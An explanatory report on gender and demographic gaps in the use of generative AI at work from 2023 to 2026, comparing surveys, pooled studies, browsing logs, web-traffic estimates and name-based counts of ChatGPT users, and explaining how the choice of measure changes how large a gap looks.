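# Gender and demographic gaps in the use of generative AI at work

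## How use of generative AI at work is counted and compared

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Since 2023, researchers in many countries have asked workers whether they use these tools in their jobs, and have often found that women use them less than men. Use also differs by age and education. Researchers disagree about how large these differences are, whether they will last, and whether they affect pay.

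Gaps in AI use would matter a good deal if the return to using AI were high. That return is the difference in pay or output that using AI causes. A simple comparison of users with non-users can't measure it, because the two groups differ in other ways. Researchers also disagree about what causes the gaps. Men and women hold different jobs, and they may differ in what they know about the tools and in how much the risks worry them. Some workers may fear a social penalty, meaning that colleagues or managers think less of a worker's competence or effort once they know the worker used AI. Employers also differ, with some telling staff to use AI or actively supporting its use and others merely allowing it.

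All of these arguments depend on estimates of how many people use generative AI, and those estimates differ. For American workers in 2025, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) lists an estimate of 21% from the Pew Research Center and one of 36% from a survey by Hartley and coauthors. A gap of a few points between men and women is small compared with the 15-point difference between these estimates.

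### What counts as use

In this literature, adoption usually means any use of generative AI for one's job, but what counts as use depends on the survey question. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. They first explained what generative AI is, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then asked a yes-or-no question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question doesn't specify a time period, so someone who drafted one work email with ChatGPT last winter has to decide whether that counts.

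In 2025, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked people aged 16 to 74 a different question, shortened here: "Have you used any generative AI tools in the last 3 months?" The sample was about 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data (2026). The full question specifies use to create content such as text, images, code or videos, so people who only look things up in a chatbot may answer no. Those who said yes then ticked one or more purposes: private, work or formal education.

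That survey yields very different rates of use at work, depending on who is in the denominator. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) reports that 15.1% of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners, used the tools for work. The EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, reports a share of about one fifth among people aged 25 to 64. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) puts work use above 50% in the main working-age groups, which must be a share of those who use the tools for any purpose.

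Survey estimates can differ even for the same age range. Bick and colleagues compared their rates with Eurostat's for workers aged 25 to 64. The two sources differed by about 3 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. The researchers point to question phrasing and the three-month window. These are unlikely to fully explain why the gap varies by country, since each survey followed the same template in every country. Sampling probably also plays a part, because Bick and colleagues used a commercial online panel.

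The recall period, the stretch of time a question covers, has a large effect on measured use. Bick and colleagues cite an Italian survey from April 2024 in which 36.7% of people had used AI in the previous twelve months but only 20.1% in the previous month.

A US Census Bureau survey of firms gives a clear example of how wording affects measured AI use. Until late 2025, the survey asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag. The narrower US wording had also made US firms appear to lag behind European ones, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), although surveys of workers put the United States ahead.

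Workers do not report some AI use because they do not notice it. Software vendors now put AI inside search engines, email and specialist programs, and a person who reads the AI summary above a page of search results may not think of that as using AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, suggests that employees may also have been reluctant to admit using AI in the early days, when companies were worried about security, whereas managers may now feel pressure to report it. Usage records, such as browsing logs, web traffic and account data, do not depend on memory or candor, but they have other gaps.

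### Any use and intensity of use

"Any use" means whether a person uses the tools at all, and "intensity" means how often, for how long and with which products. Figures for the two can differ widely even within one survey. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2% had done so in the past week and 12% every day, according to figures that Allen takes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults.

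Other surveys define users differently. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts only people who use AI for work at least once a month, which came to 45% of American workers in the summer of 2026. Gallup found that 52% of US employees used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, with 30% using it frequently and 15% daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup asked about AI in general, which is broader than generative AI.

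Hours of use are harder to measure than whether someone uses generative AI at all. Bick and colleagues asked users on how many days in the past week they had used the tools and roughly how long they had used them each day. They converted each range of answers to a single number, so "15 to 60 minutes" became 37.5 minutes and "more than 4 hours" became 4 hours, which must understate use by the heaviest users. By this method, American workers spent 5.2% of all their work hours using generative AI in early 2026, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap was much smaller for any use at all, with the share of workers who used the tools only 18% to 68% higher in the United States than in those six countries.

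The benefits that workers report are even more concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. A comparison based on any use of AI counts these workers the same as someone who opens a chatbot once a month.

### How many workers use it now

The best like-for-like figures come from Bick and colleagues, who asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same question in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Since the previous spring, the rate had risen by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by about one point at most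 in Germany, France and Italy.

More recent American figures are close to that 43%. The Real-Time Population Survey shows 45% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) and 40.5% in August (Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*). Compared with the 40.7% of November 2025, these figures show no clear upward trend, although Gallup's broader measure was still rising in mid-2026.

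Older European figures are far lower. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) puts use at 12% of workers across 35 countries in 2024, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Much of the difference must arise because the 32% figure is more recent and covers only six large or digitally advanced economies, so neither figure should be quoted as a European rate without its year and list of countries.

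### Exposure and comparisons within a job

These averages combine occupations with very different rates of use. In the pooled American data from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 81% of computer programmers used generative AI at work, against 11% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Part of the reason is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could speed up or perform. In one widely used method, an occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks for which researchers judge that a language model could at least double a worker's productivity.

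Exposure is a forecast of what the technology could do, and it predicts actual use only moderately well. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical work scores high on exposure, but relatively few clerical workers use the tools. The researchers suggest that modest technology skills and data privacy rules may hold them back.

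Even a perfectly accurate score would leave much of the variation in adoption unexplained, because people who do nearly the same work make different choices about using generative AI. Adoption rates exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but only about one in six occupations had a rate above 70%, and no task had a rate that high.

A raw gap between men and women in AI use can reflect the jobs they hold as well as how they behave within the same job. If more men work as programmers and more women as receptionists, men will use AI more on average even if men and women in each job use it equally. To measure the within-job gap, researchers compare men and women in the same occupation and, where possible, the same workplace. Some also account for the tasks people do. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research on ChatGPT that compared men and women in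 the same professions and workplaces, including people with a similar mix of tasks.

Another approach is a decomposition, which splits a gap into a part attributed to measured differences between groups and an unexplained part. Bick and colleagues applied one to the gap between the United States and Europe, which averaged 10.9 points across their pooled 2025 and 2026 surveys. They used the American relationship between AI use and age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size to estimate how large a gap the differences in those traits between the European and American workforces would produce. These differences accounted for 6.1 points, or 55% of the total. The remaining 45% is whatever the chosen traits do not capture. When they added employer encouragement, the decomposition accounted for nearly all of the gap. The unexplained part is therefore weak evidence for any particular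 cause, and the explained part is a statistical association that may not be causal.

### Points, ratios and odds

The gender gap in use is men's rate minus women's, in percentage points, unless a writer names another measure. Writers often do, and the choice affects how large the gap looks. For example, Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, cites a study pooling many surveys in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. The gap is 8.5 percentage points or, in relative terms, women's rate is about 18% lower than men's.

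- The gap in percentage points is 47.8 − 39.3 = 8.5.
- Relative to men's rate, the gap is 8.5 ÷ 47.8 = 0.178, so women are about 18% less likely to use AI.
- Relative to women's rate, it is 8.5 ÷ 39.3 = 0.216, so men are about 22% more likely to use it.
- The odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. For men they are 47.8 ÷ 52.2 = 0.916 and for women 39.3 ÷ 60.7 = 0.647. Since 0.647 ÷ 0.916 = 0.71, women's odds are about 29% lower.

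All four statements are correct. Research papers report odds because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. The usual mistake is to read "29% lower odds" as "29% less likely". The two are nearly the same when very few people use a tool, but they differ widely when around 40% or 50% do.

The measures can also disagree about whether a gap is closing. The gap in points equals men's rate multiplied by women's proportional shortfall (here 47.8 × 0.178 = 8.5). If men's rate quadruples while the shortfall shrinks by only a third, the point gap grows even as women catch up in relative terms. Invented figures for a tool spreading through a workforce make this visible:

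| Stage | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women less likely by | Women's odds lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 7% | 3 | 30% | 32% |
| Middle | 40% | 32% | 8 | 20% | 29% |
| Late | 90% | 85% | 5 | 6% | 37% |

Between the early and middle stages, the percentage-point gap more than doubles, even though the ratio of the two rates moves closer to one. Between the middle and late stages, the point gap shrinks and the ratio moves closer still to one, but the gap in odds widens because women make up a larger share of the few people who still do not use the tool. It is safest to report both rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves. For questions about pay across a whole workforce, the point gap is usually more useful because it shows how many more women in every hundred would have to start using AI to match men.

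Miscounting also affects the measures differently. Suppose a question misses a quarter of the users of each sex. The rates in the example fall to 35.9% and 29.5%, and the gap drops from 8.5 points to 6.4, but women are still 18% less likely than men to use AI. If the question misses a larger share of one sex's users than the other's, every measure is wrong.

Sampling error also limits comparisons between groups. In a simple random survey of 3,000 workers, half of them women, with usage rates near 40%, the gap between men and women has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Bick and colleagues had a sample of about that size in each country in 2026, so a 3-point gap in one country's results for that year could easily be chance. For the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026, the same calculation gives a margin of about 1.3 points.

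## The size of the gender gap from 2023 to 2026

In surveys from 2023 and 2024, men were usually well ahead of women in using generative AI. By early 2026, the gap in whether people used it at all had almost vanished among American adults and was about 4 or 5 percentage points among workers. Men were still clearly ahead in daily use and in the use of several individual tools. However, researchers who pool surveys from around the world think the gap stopped closing in early 2025. Putting the figures on the same scale removes much of this disagreement, but some of it is probably real.

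### The first surveys and the pooled study of 2024

In a 2023 American survey by the media company Charter, women were 13 percentage points less likely than men to say they used generative AI in their jobs, according to *How to address the AI adoption gender gap* by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff. A 2024 survey of American households also found a 13-point gap, with 50% of men and 37% of women using the tools. Researchers in Denmark found a wider gap among people in the same occupations.

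*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people. The team searched Google Scholar for research that recorded both gender and use of generative AI, according to the essay *Are women missing out on AI*. The pooled sample does not represent the world's workers, because it depends on which groups other researchers happened to study. Researchers who find a gap may also be more likely to write about it than those who find none, which would raise the pooled estimate.

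An earlier version by Otis and colleagues covered 16 studies, 100,000 people and 26 countries. In both versions, they found that women used the tools less in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. This consistency is more convincing than any single number, because the surveys differed so much that one flaw in sampling or wording is unlikely to explain all of the results. A shared reporting bias could still explain them if men everywhere overstate their use of new technology or women understate theirs. The researchers therefore also estimated the share of women among the users of popular AI platforms, which does not depend on self-reports.

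Press accounts differ on the size of the pooled gap. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* puts it at about 20%, and Fortune (2026) at about 25%. *Are women missing out on AI*, which describes an earlier version of the research, gives 24.6%. Tom's Guide's *Women are 20% less likely to use AI* reports that women were 22% less likely than men to use the tools in 12 of the 18 studies, which leaves out a third of the evidence. Some of the spread is probably because the researchers added studies as they revised the paper. Together, these reports suggest that women were between a fifth and a quarter less likely than men to use generative AI. If 40% of men use it, that is a gap of 8 to 10 percentage points.

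Otis and colleagues also looked at data from a study in Kenya that gave men and women the same chance to try the technology. Women were still 13.1% less likely to use it, eWeek reports, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. It might be part of it, since this gap is smaller than the pooled gap, but the Kenyan participants differed from the people in the other surveys in too many ways for a direct comparison.

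### The 2026 update

Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, three of the four original researchers, published a much larger version of the study in 2026, with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Its pooled usage rates, 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women, come from roughly 319,000 respondents in studies that covered both sexes. Ethier reports that the gap narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. The researchers expect it to shrink further as people become familiar with the tools, but they think institutional, organizational and social obstacles will stop it from closing without some intervention. In their web-traffic data, women also spend less time in the tools than men.

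Tom's Guide gave a gap of 22% for the 2024 study, relative to men's rate. The headline of Ethier's article also gives 22% for 2026, but relative to women's rate. The 2026 gap is 18% relative to men's rate.

Even the 18% overstates the current gap, because it combines surveys from several years. If the overall figure is 22% and the figure since early 2025 is 16%, the earlier surveys must have averaged more than 22%. If the 16% is also relative to women's rate, women have recently been about 14% less likely than men to use the tools.

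Pooled rates can also be misleading when surveys have different proportions of men and women. Suppose one survey covers 800 male and 200 female programmers, and 80% of each sex use AI. Another covers 200 men and 800 women in office administration, and 30% of each sex use it. Pooling all 2,000 people gives a rate of 70% for men and 40% for women, although neither survey has a gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the gap within each survey and then averaging the gaps. If the rates of 47.8% and 39.3% were calculated by pooling all respondents, some of the 8.5-point difference could come from differences in the surveys' proportions of men and women.

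### The closing gap among American adults

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from the United States. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used an AI chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). In the center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, the rates were 50% and 47%. Women's use had risen by 19 points in about two years, compared with 11 points for men. The gap also shrank in relative terms. Women went from being 28% less likely than men to use chatbots to 6% less likely, and their odds of use went from 39% lower to 11% lower.

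For a survey of that size, the difference between men and women has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, even with ideal random sampling. The center could therefore reasonably describe men and women as equally likely to use chatbots, but a true gap of 5 points would also fit the data. If the 2024 survey was of similar size, the fall from 11 points to 3 is too large to be sampling error.

The center also changed its question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. The 2026 figures are for people who say they ever use one, without that filter. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one. If more men than women had tried a chatbot and dropped it, the new wording would shrink the gap even if nobody's behavior had changed. The new wording seems unlikely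 to account for most of an 8-point fall, but it could account for a point or two.

Men still use chatbots more often. In the 2026 survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily, a gap of 7 points. Dividing these figures by the rates of any use gives daily rates of about 54% among male users and 43% among female users. If women's rate of any use rose to 50% and 43% of female users still used chatbots daily, the gap in daily use would be almost 6 points. Most of the daily gap therefore comes from how often existing users use chatbots, and getting more women to try them would do little to close it.

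The Pew survey found that half of men and 47% of women use AI at all. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* (2026) cites these figures as daily rates. The daily rates are roughly half as high, and the gap between men and women is more than twice as wide.

The survey also shows large differences between tools:

| Chatbot | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
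| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini | 29% | 20% | 9 |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% | −2 |
| Grok | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| Claude | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| Character.ai | 4% | 2% | 2 |

A survey covering only ChatGPT would show no gender gap, while one covering only Copilot would show women 41% less likely to use it. Adding up the rows suggests that male chatbot users use about 2.6 of these tools on average and female users about 2.2. Copilot is especially relevant to work because Microsoft sells it to employers alongside its office software, so the gap in its use may partly reflect who gets a license as well as who wants one.

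Among employed adults, 40% of men and 35% of women used chatbots for tasks at work. This 5-point gap is larger than the 3-point gap among all adults in using chatbots for any purpose. In the United States, near-parity in overall use comes partly from uses that have little to do with work. Men and women were within 2 points of each other in using chatbots for medical advice, for diet or fitness information, and to create or edit images or videos. Women were slightly more likely to use them for emotional support (11% versus 8%). Men led by 6 points both in searching for information and in using chatbots for fun.

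### The gap among workers

The widest recent comparison of use at work is the seven-country survey by Bick and colleagues, which covered about 55,000 workers in its 2025 and 2026 rounds. Men were more likely than women to use generative AI in every country except Germany, but the average gap was only 4 percentage points. The gaps by education and age were much larger, at 25 points between workers with and without a university degree and 14 points between workers aged 45 or under and older workers.

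About 34% of workers across the seven countries used AI at work in 2026. A 4-point gap at that level means roughly 36% of men and 32% of women used it, so women were about 11% less likely to do so. In Pew Research Center's figures for employed Americans, women were 12.5% less likely. The agreement is reassuring because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling addresses, while Bick and colleagues used a commercial online panel.

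The small lead for German women could be due to chance. With about 8,000 respondents per country over the two rounds, the gap in any one country has a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin for the seven-country average is below 1 point, although that calculation does not account for any bias in who joins an online panel.

Bick and colleagues note that their gender gap is smaller than the gaps in surveys from 2023 and 2024. The gap may have shrunk, but the surveys also covered different populations and used different questions, which could also explain the difference. The drop from Charter's 13 points in 2023 to 4 or 5 points in 2026 is too large to dismiss and suggests that the gap narrowed, but because of these survey differences, it is not a reliable measure of how much.

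Repeated surveys are better for measuring change. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares frequent use by British men and women in 2023 and 2024. The gap in frequent use at work fell from 3.5 percentage points to 2.2, while the gap in frequent personal use rose from 4.6 to 5.7. Both changes are small enough that chance could explain them, and they give no sign that the gap was closing rapidly. During that year, American men were still much more likely than American women to use generative AI at all.

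Surveys disagree on whether men are more likely than women to use AI daily. The American research organization NORC polled 1,121 adults in August 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2025). It found that men and women were equally likely to use AI daily at work, but men were more likely to use it occasionally and women were more likely not to use it. This is almost the reverse of Pew's finding that men and women are equally likely to be users but men are more likely to be daily users. The difference may be partly because NORC asked about AI in general at work, whereas Pew's daily figure covers chatbots for any purpose.

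The small sample is probably a bigger problem. If about six in ten of NORC's respondents had jobs, and around 15% of workers used AI daily, the margin of error on the gender gap would be about 5 points, so the poll could easily miss a moderate gap. Lean In's *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit* reports a larger gap, with 33% of men and 27% of women using AI daily or constantly at their jobs. Lean In campaigns for women's advancement at work, so it has an interest in the result, but its 6-point gap is close to the 7-point gap Pew found for daily use in general.

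### How the gap can look both closed and stalled

The table puts the main figures on the same two scales.

| Source and population | Measure | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US adults, 2024 | Ever used a chatbot | 39% | 28% | 11 | 28% |
| Pew Research Center, US adults, 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, employed US adults, 2026 | Use for tasks at work | 40% | 35% | 5 | 13% |
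| Pew Research Center, US adults, 2026 | Daily use | 27% | 20% | 7 | 26% |
| Lean In, workers, undated | Daily or constant use at work | 33% | 27% | 6 | 18% |
| Cranney and colleagues, worldwide pool, reported by Ethier | Any use | 47.8% | 39.3% | 8.5 | 18% |

Lean In reports that men are 22% more likely than women to be heavy users. The relative gap in the worldwide pool is also 22%, although the absolute gap is 6 percentage points in Lean In's data and 8.5 in the pool.

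The recent figures for workers are closer to the pooled estimate than the headlines suggest. Women are about 11% less likely than men to use AI at work in the seven-country survey and about 13% less likely in the Pew survey. The stalled figure of 16% becomes about 14% when it is also measured relative to men's rate of use. Gaps reported as "4 points" in one article and "16%" in another are similar in size, because the first is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative difference.

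When the relative gap between men and women stops narrowing, the gap in percentage points can still grow. If men remain 16% more likely than women to use AI while women's rate rises from 30% to 50%, the gap grows from 4.8 to 8 percentage points. The American figures are stronger evidence of convergence because the gap narrowed on both measures.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured among all adults or among workers. In the American data, the gap is larger for work tasks than for use of any kind, while in the British data, the gap in frequent use was larger for personal use than for work. Similarly, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports that Italian women use chatbots less often than men and for fewer activities, but mostly for work or study. A figure for all adults could therefore understate the gap at work in one country and overstate it in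 another.

The disagreement over whether the gap has closed or stalled probably partly reflects real differences between countries. American men and women are about equally likely to have used the tools at all, but this is weak evidence about countries where fewer people have tried them. The worldwide trend also depends on which surveys are included each year. Suppose that every survey in early 2025 comes from countries that adopted AI early, where the gap is 16%. A year later, the gap in those countries has fallen to 12%, but half of that year's surveys come from late-adopting countries, where it has fallen from 24% to 20%. The average is still 16%, even though the gap has narrowed in both groups.

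These numbers are invented, and the stall could be real. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same question in the same countries over time. Pew comes close to doing that for the United States, so it is more certain that the American gap in whether people use AI at all has narrowed than that the worldwide gap has stalled. The American evidence on how often people use AI is weaker, because the 7-point gap in daily use comes from a single survey and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

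### Results from late 2026

Much of the research published on the gap in 2026 uses data collected months earlier. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), published in the second quarter, finds that gender differences persisted, but its polls are from April, August and November 2025. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park and Anderson, 2026), which Pew Research Center published in October, uses the same February survey of 5,119 adults as the center's June report, so it adds no evidence about the second half of the year.

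Men and women in Australia use AI at nearly the same rate. *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026), published in July by the market research company Roy Morgan, reports that the country had 6.8 million male and 6.7 million female AI users, so men made up 50.3% of the total. Women are slightly more than half of Australian adults, so men's rate of use must be a little higher than women's. Men and women also chose different platforms, as they do in the United States. The figures cover AI use in general and do not show whether Australian women use AI at work as much as men do.

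AI use at work was rising slowly among American employees overall. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, each one or two points higher than in the second quarter. American women had caught up with men in any use of chatbots when use was growing much faster, with the share of all adults who used them rising from 33% to 49%. If the gap narrows mainly because women start later than men, slower growth in use could slow any further narrowing at work.

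## What usage records show that surveys do not

Nearly all of the figures so far depend on people describing their own use of AI. If men exaggerate their use or women understate it, a survey can show a gap that doesn't exist. Usage records provide a check, and they mostly support the view that women have caught up with men, or nearly so, in whether they use the most popular chatbot. They also suggest that men spend more time on AI tools, at least on computers. The records are much weaker evidence about use at work, because they mainly cover personal accounts and personal devices.

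### A survey and browsing logs side by side

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (October 2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, comes closest to a direct check of survey answers against usage records. It combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with logs of desktop browsing. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI and less likely to report using it regularly. The logs showed no statistically significant difference between men and women in whether they had ever used it. Among those who had, however, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%.

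Over ten hours of browsing, that is about 28 minutes for men and 17 for women. The difference is consistent with Pew Research Center's finding that men use chatbots more often, and measuring it didn't rely on people remembering or admitting their use. But these are shares of browsing time, which also depend on what else people do online. A woman who spends as many minutes on ChatGPT as a man, but twice as long online overall, would have half his share. A few men who work in a chatbot all day could also raise the men's average.

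The result for any use is not conclusive, because a small panel can miss a small gap. The logs come from the National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern University. According to its *For Researchers* page, the project has collected browsing data from about 10,000 people since November 2022 and has 2,000 to 3,000 active participants. If the comparison used only a panel the size of the active group, half of them women and about half of them AI users, the margin of error on the gender gap would be around 4 percentage points. Even with all 10,000 people, it would be about 2 points. The logs are therefore compatible with the 3-point gap in Pew's 2026 survey of American adults, but would be hard to reconcile with a gap as large as the 11 points of 2024.

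Panel members also chose to take part. The National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* describes a mix of volunteers and paid panelists recruited by survey companies. They install a browser extension that records which sites they visit, which tab is active and whether they are at the computer. Women who agree to this may be more comfortable with technology than women in general. If that is less true of the men, the panel would understate the gap. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the survey is wrong where it differs from the logs.

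The desktop logs also miss a lot of AI use:

- They leave out phones. The Observatory has phone apps too, but the Shorenstein results are for desktop browsing.
- They probably leave out most work computers. Pew Research Center gives this warning about a browsing study of its own, in which people registered their personal devices. Many employers also restrict what staff can install.
- They leave out AI inside other software, such as Copilot in a word processor or a coding assistant in a programmer's editor.
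- The extension doesn't record private browsing windows, which someone who wanted to hide AI use might well choose.

The second and third of these matter most for the gap at work. A programmer who uses AI all day through an editor on a company laptop could appear in the logs as someone who never uses it.

### Phones and computers give different answers

Leaving out phones probably makes women look like lighter users than they are. Comscore's *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026) uses a panel of Americans who let the audience-measurement company follow their activity. For each chatbot, Comscore divides women's share of visitors by their share of the internet population and multiplies by 100, and does the same for men. In March 2026, the desktop index for ChatGPT was 92 for women and 107 for men. Since 92 ÷ 107 = 0.86, women were about 14% less likely than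 men to visit it on a computer. The same calculation for the other figures gives this table:

| Women's likelihood of visiting, compared with men's | Desktop, March 2025 | Desktop, March 2026 | Mobile, March 2025 | Mobile, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22% lower | 14% lower | 3% lower | 30% higher |
| Copilot | 36% lower | 11% lower | 3% higher | 60% higher |
| Gemini | 8% higher | 10% lower | 32% lower | 44% higher |

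In March 2026, men used all three tools more than women did on computers, while women used them more on phones. Some of the difference between 4.6% and 2.9% of browsing time could therefore come from women doing more of their chatting on a phone.

I would not lean hard on the phone figures, though.

According to Comscore, women went from being 32% less likely than men to visit Gemini on mobile to 44% more likely within a year. Habits rarely change that fast, so a change in the panel or in what counts as a visit seems a more likely explanation. The figures also conflict with Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026). Both could be right only if men were far more likely than women to visit Gemini on computers, but Comscore shows them only slightly more likely to do so.

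### How web-traffic companies estimate visitors' sex

Website operators usually don't know whether a visitor is a man or a woman. Companies that sell traffic estimates track the browsing of a panel of people, combine that with other data, and scale the results up to the whole population. Similarweb's panel covers millions of internet users and includes some demographic information. Its competitor Semrush relies more on inference, estimating age and gender from browsing patterns, according to *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), which calls the result a "tentative view" of who the users are.

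Inferring gender from browsing could exaggerate the gap for technical tools. If a model has learned that visitors to programming sites are usually men, it will tend to classify a female programmer as a man, and her visits to Claude will count as male use. How often this happens is unknown, but in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, researchers at OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, found that the two sites most closely linked to Claude's audience were GitHub and Stack Overflow, both programming sites.

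The pooled study by Otis and colleagues used Similarweb data. eWeek reports that women made up 42% of ChatGPT's website users worldwide, 42.4% of Perplexity's and 31.2% of Claude's. Women made up only 27.2% of people downloading the ChatGPT app worldwide and 25.2% in the United States. The National Partnership for Women & Families dates the 42% figure to 2022–2024, but attributes it to users' names rather than web traffic. eWeek published the other figures in September 2025 without saying which months they cover.

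If equal numbers of men and women are online, women's 42% share of ChatGPT visitors means they were 28% less likely than men to visit the site (42 ÷ 58 = 0.72). The same calculation gives a gap of 55% for Claude and 63% for app downloads worldwide.

Surveys and usage records give similar shares of women among the websites' users. Pew's figures imply that women were about 42% of American chatbot users in 2024 and about 31% of Claude's American users in 2026. The match is partly luck, since the dates and countries differ and Pew rounds its percentages. Still, it suggests that the large gap in the early surveys was mostly real.

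Women's share of app downloads in the United States, at 25%, is far below what Pew's survey implies for 2024. Men may have downloaded the app early while women stayed with the website, or the download estimate may be poor.

More recent traffic data from the OECD.AI researchers cover visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 37 countries from February 2024 to March 2026. On average, men used the chatbots at a higher rate than women, but the gap was fairly small. It narrowed in 2025 and widened again in 2026. Men's rate was nearly double women's in South Korea and also much higher in Germany and Italy. Women had the higher rate in nine countries, including Singapore, Mexico, Ireland and Finland.

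The traffic data for Germany seem to conflict with Bick and colleagues' finding that German women were slightly ahead in using generative AI at work. The results could both be true, because the traffic data cover use for any purpose, not just work. For the United States, the OECD.AI researchers found that men's use grew relatively faster in 2025, whereas Pew found that women gained ground between 2024 and early 2026. The traffic data exclude apps, which might explain this conflict if American women moved to the ChatGPT app.

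The researchers' national usage rates correlate with Eurostat's survey at 0.63. This somewhat supports their estimates of how many people use chatbots in each country, but it doesn't test the split between men and women. They also warn that traffic estimates can be unreliable for smaller countries, so the lead for women in places like Finland may not be real.

### First names on ChatGPT accounts

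OpenAI doesn't collect its users' gender, so its researchers infer it from first names. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) matched names against lists of typically male and female names. One list came from US Social Security data and another from a worldwide registry, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*. The researchers left out names that were ambiguous or missing from the lists, Quartz reports.

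In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, about 80% of the weekly users whose names could be classified had masculine names when ChatGPT was new. The share with feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. If the population had equal numbers of men and women, women would have been 75% less likely than men to use ChatGPT at first, 41% less likely in January 2024, and 8% more likely in July 2025.

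Women have kept that lead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that over half of the users it could classify in the first quarter had feminine names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where feminine names lead by the most. Masculine names are most dominant in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. In India, OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* finds that men are still ahead but the gap has begun to narrow.

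Names are an imperfect guide to gender, partly because customs differ between countries. WIPO's *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary* gives the example of Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in many other places. WIPO therefore recommends combining names with information such as nationality. In its public data, OpenAI accepts only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time, which avoids many mistakes but excludes many people. Charlie, for example, would be excluded because PatentsView's *Gender attribution* gives the name a 90% chance of being male in the United States.

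Leaving out users whose names can't be classified skews the estimated gender split unless it removes men and women at the same rate. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 male and 500 female users, and the name lists can classify 70% of the men's names and 76% of the women's. That leaves 350 men and 380 women, so women appear to be 52% of users instead of 50%. The lists could also be worse at classifying names from countries where most users are men, which would also inflate women's share worldwide. The error could equally understate women's share.

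It is therefore uncertain whether women have overtaken men on ChatGPT. The rise from 20% to 52% is more certain, because errors in the lists could produce it only if they differed greatly between 2022 and 2025. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) similarly describes the method as good enough for broad trends but not as a scientifically accurate measure. Pew's 2026 survey, which found no gap in ChatGPT use among Americans, also suggests rough parity.

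Gender parity on ChatGPT doesn't imply parity at work. OpenAI's figures cover only consumer plans, where most messages are unrelated to work. They also cover only one company's chatbot, and men outnumber women on several others.

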